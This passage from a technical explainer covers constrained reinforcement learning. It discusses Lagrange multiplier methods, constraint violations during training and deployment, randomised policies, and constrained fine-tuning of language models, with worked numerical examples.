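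Lu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm solves each maximisation accurately enough, the last policy has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after order $1/\varepsilon^2$ multiplier updates. The bound on the total number of policy gradient evaluations is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. A very large $\kappa$ makes the maximisation numerically difficult, and a very small one brings back the ordinary Lagrangian with its ties.

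The method also works with neural networks. On simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, its reported performance is comparable to that of CPO and PPO-Lag, which adds a multiplier update to the standard algorithm PPO. This is a respectable result against two older, carefully engineered algorithms, but the better theory did not clearly improve performance on these tasks.

### Breaking the limit during training

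A guarantee for the last iterate does not rule out constraint violations earlier in training, and a guarantee for the average can hide them. In the five-round cycle above, the average excess cost is zero because the slow rounds offset the fast ones. If the rounds within the limit count as zero instead, the average excess is $\tfrac25 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine the agent incurs the excess costs.

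In the augmented Lagrangian table, every policy exceeds the budget when the multiplier starts at 0, but the policies approach the budget from below when it starts at 12. A designer who can estimate an upper bound on the optimal multiplier can therefore guard against violations by starting the multiplier above its optimal value and accepting poor rewards at first. The example has exact cost values and no learning errors, so in practice this would only reduce violations.

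The problem matters most when the agent must learn from its own experience. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) adapts RPG-PD to this case. In every round, the agent either collects a batch of new runs with its current policy or adds one new run to its existing data. It then estimates the values from the data and applies the regularised updates. Each intermediate policy therefore runs in the environment at least once, where it can actually violate the constraints.

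Noise in the cost estimates makes the bias from the shrinking multiplier hard to detect. If the agent works fast with probability 0.4, the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.49. Estimating the expected cost with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,400 runs. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.05, so the bias of 0.06 at $\tau = 0.01$ would be barely visible.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

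The state-augmentation method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps updating the multiplier while the policy is in use, instead of forcing training to converge. A smaller step size $\eta$ lowers the upper bound on lost reward, $\eta B^2/2$, but makes the multiplier change more slowly.

For repeated fast-or-slow decisions, $B$ is 0.6, the largest difference between a single cost and the budget. A step size of $\eta = 1$ then limits the loss to 0.18 per decision, and $\eta = 0.1$ limits it to 0.018. But the multiplier changes more slowly with a smaller step. The algorithm starts it at 0, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the agent works fast 100 times in a row before the multiplier reaches 6, and by then its total cost is 60 units over budget. With $\eta = 1$ the excess is 6 units. Starting the multiplier near 6 avoids most of the excess in both cases.

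Ordinary primal-dual training could run forever in the same way, since its policies also meet the requirements on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the monitoring problem, with 400,000 blocks of ten steps. The multiplier for region $R_1$ passed the critical value of 1 at about block 382,000, but the agent changed its behaviour only at about block 390,000, because it first had to relearn the policy for that situation. In their own method, the agent had already learned both policies, so it switched in the same block that the multiplier passed 1. The step sizes in the two experiments differed greatly, so the delays are not directly comparable, but relearning causes a delay at any step size.

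This preparation takes a lot of computation. For the larger monitoring task, with four regions, training took a million iterations with runs of 20 steps because the policy had to cover all combinations of four multipliers. When the trained policy was run, the multipliers changed after every step. One step does not generally give the unbiased average that the main theorem assumes, but the test runs still met the requirements.

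A running multiplier can also adjust to a change in the starting states. If more runs of the Left/Right example begin at Left, costs rise, the multiplier goes up, and the agent moves less often, without retraining. This works only if the system can measure costs during deployment and carry the multiplier over from one run to the next.

### Deploying a policy that randomises

A training method can find a randomised optimal policy only if its policy class contains one. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can represent "always fast" and "always slow" but no mixture of them. For continuous actions, many algorithms sample from a bell curve around a learned mean. Such a policy is random, but it has only one peak, so it cannot represent an optimal policy that mixes two distant actions and avoids the bad ones between them.

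Engineers often switch off the randomness after training and let the agent take its most probable action. This makes sense in an ordinary MDP, but under a shared budget it can go wrong in both directions:

| Problem | Optimal randomised policy | Most probable action | Result of always taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast or slow, budget 0.4 | fast with probability 0.4 | slow | earns 4 instead of 6.4 |
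| fast or slow, budget 0.6 | fast with probability 0.6 | fast | costs 1, over the budget of 0.6 |
| machine, budget 1/2 | overload with probability 1/3 | run normally | earns 2 instead of 3 |
| Left/Right, start at Left with probability 0.6 | stay with probability 1/3 | move | costs 0.2, over the budget of 0 |

The designer should test the policy in the exact form that will run. If random behaviour is unacceptable, the designer should search for a good deterministic policy from the start, perhaps one that uses a clock or a counter, because rounding a randomised policy does not guarantee a good deterministic one.

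If the probabilities of the starting states change, the designer needs to check again whether the policy meets the cost limit, even if nothing else about the environment has changed. If the designer has recorded the policy's expected cost from each starting state, this only requires averaging those costs, weighted by the new probabilities, with no further runs. Finding the new optimal policy, however, requires more training.

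### Fine-tuning language models under a constraint

Developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning to make their answers more useful, and may also want to limit the average harmfulness of the answers. In the simplest formulation, the prompt $x$ is the starting state and the whole answer $y$ is a single action, with a reward $r(x,y)$ for usefulness and a cost $c(x,y)$ for harm. The objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, equal to a weight $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

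The KL penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus. For each multiplier $\lambda$, there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. No ties remain, so the optimal multiplier now identifies the optimal policy. There is no bias to correct either, as long as the developer wants the model to stay close to the reference anyway and does not add the penalty merely to stabilise training.

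How precisely training must find the multiplier depends on $\tau$. Differentiating the formula shows that raising $\lambda$ by a small amount lowers the expected cost by that amount times

$$\frac{\text{average variance of the cost for a given prompt}}{\tau}.$$

If there is one prompt with two possible answers, corresponding to "fast" and "slow", and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2, the variance of the cost at the optimum is 0.24. An error of 0.1 in the multiplier then changes the expected cost by about 0.012 at $\tau = 2$ and by about 0.24 at $\tau = 0.1$. A weak KL penalty therefore brings back much of the instability, even though the optimum is still unique. Training a network only approximates the formula, and the scores for usefulness and harm also usually come from learned models with errors of their own.

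A model that meets the limit at its training temperature may break it at a lower one. Developers often lower the temperature to sharpen the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the choice between the two answers depends on a single word, this reduces a probability of 0.4 to 0.31 and raises one of 0.6 to 0.69.

A limit on average harm also lets a model offset more harm on some prompts with less on others. Suppose that two kinds of prompt are equally common and correspond to $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two-state problem, with a harm limit of 0.5, $\tau = 1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability. The optimal model gives the harmful answer to 88% of the prompts of the first kind and 12% of those of the second. If users start to send the first kind 80% of the time, average harm rises to 0.73, although the model has not changed.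 A developer who wants to protect the users behind each kind of prompt needs a separate limit for each and has to accept a lower reward.
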